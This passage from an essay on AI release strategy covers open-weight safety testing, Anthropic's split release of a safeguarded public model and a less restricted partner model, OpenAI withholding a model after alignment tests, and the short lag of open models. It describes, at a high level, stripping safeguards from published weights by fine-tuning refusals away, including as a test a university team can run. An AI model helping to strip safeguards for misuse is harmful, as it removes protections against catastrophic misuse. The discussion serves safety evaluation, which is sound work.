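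This is a much better test than checking whether the published version refuses bad requests, because attackers will modify that version. OpenAI didn't retrain the rival open models in the same way, so the comparison probably makes gpt-oss look worse relative to them than it was. But OpenAI could only use the training methods of 2025, and anyone who has the weights can use later ones. The exercise also covered only two kinds of catastrophic misuse, not what years of conversation with such a model might do to people.

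In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that both use the same base model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This lets a security firm get help that Anthropic wouldn't give to everybody. Anthropic can also adjust the safeguards after release. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists an update that made Fable 5's biology safeguards raise far fewer false alarms.

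The method depends on Anthropic keeping the weights private. If it published them, anyone with enough skill could remove the safeguards from Fable and have something close to Mythos.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the public version came less than three months after Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of this kind. Three months may be long enough to build and test a filter for requests about hacking, but it is too short to learn anything about habits.

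Companies also still withhold models outright. According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, and it released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company gives up much less by withholding a model when a replacement is only weeks away.

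Withholding a model achieves less if others soon publish comparable ones. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average, and by early December the researcher Sebastian Raschka put the gap at about three months. The gap depends on the measure. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not.

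If a company keeps a dangerous ability to itself, people may still be able to download something similar only three or four months later. This greatly weakens the case for withholding as a permanent policy. The delay can still be useful if somebody uses it to repair software or warn the banks. It is much less useful against a slow social harm, because nobody would have a remedy ready in that time. The delay is short partly because laboratories keep deciding to publish.

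### What a university group can do

The imaginary team's model has a few billion parameters and is far behind the best open models, so withholding the weights would hinder swindlers very little. Any marginal risk from releasing them probably comes from what is unusual about the model. If the team trained it on intimate conversations, for example, it might repeat private details or be unusually good at winning people's affection. The team should test for these risks first.

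A university group can't easily copy some of the companies' methods, such as running a cloud service with staff on call at night or spending millions of dollars on imitating an attacker. But it can spend a few days training the refusals out of its own model to see what the model can do without them. It can also copy Anthropic's division on a small scale, with a filtered demo for the public and an unfiltered model for approved researchers. If it has trained the model in several sizes, it can release the smallest first.

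A university is better placed than a company to find experts in other fields. OpenAI had to look outside for people to study credibility, extremism and bias, and found several of them at universities, while a university team may be able to find a psychologist in the next building. OpenAI also published the legal agreement it used for sharing GPT-2 with partners, so other groups don't have to write one from scratch. Someone outside the team should decide which researchers get access, so that the team can't turn down its critics.

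Before sending anyone the weights, the team should assume they will be on a public website within a week, as Llama's were. If it could accept that, giving copies to vetted researchers is a reasonable choice. Otherwise, it should keep the weights on its own machines and let visiting researchers run their experiments there.
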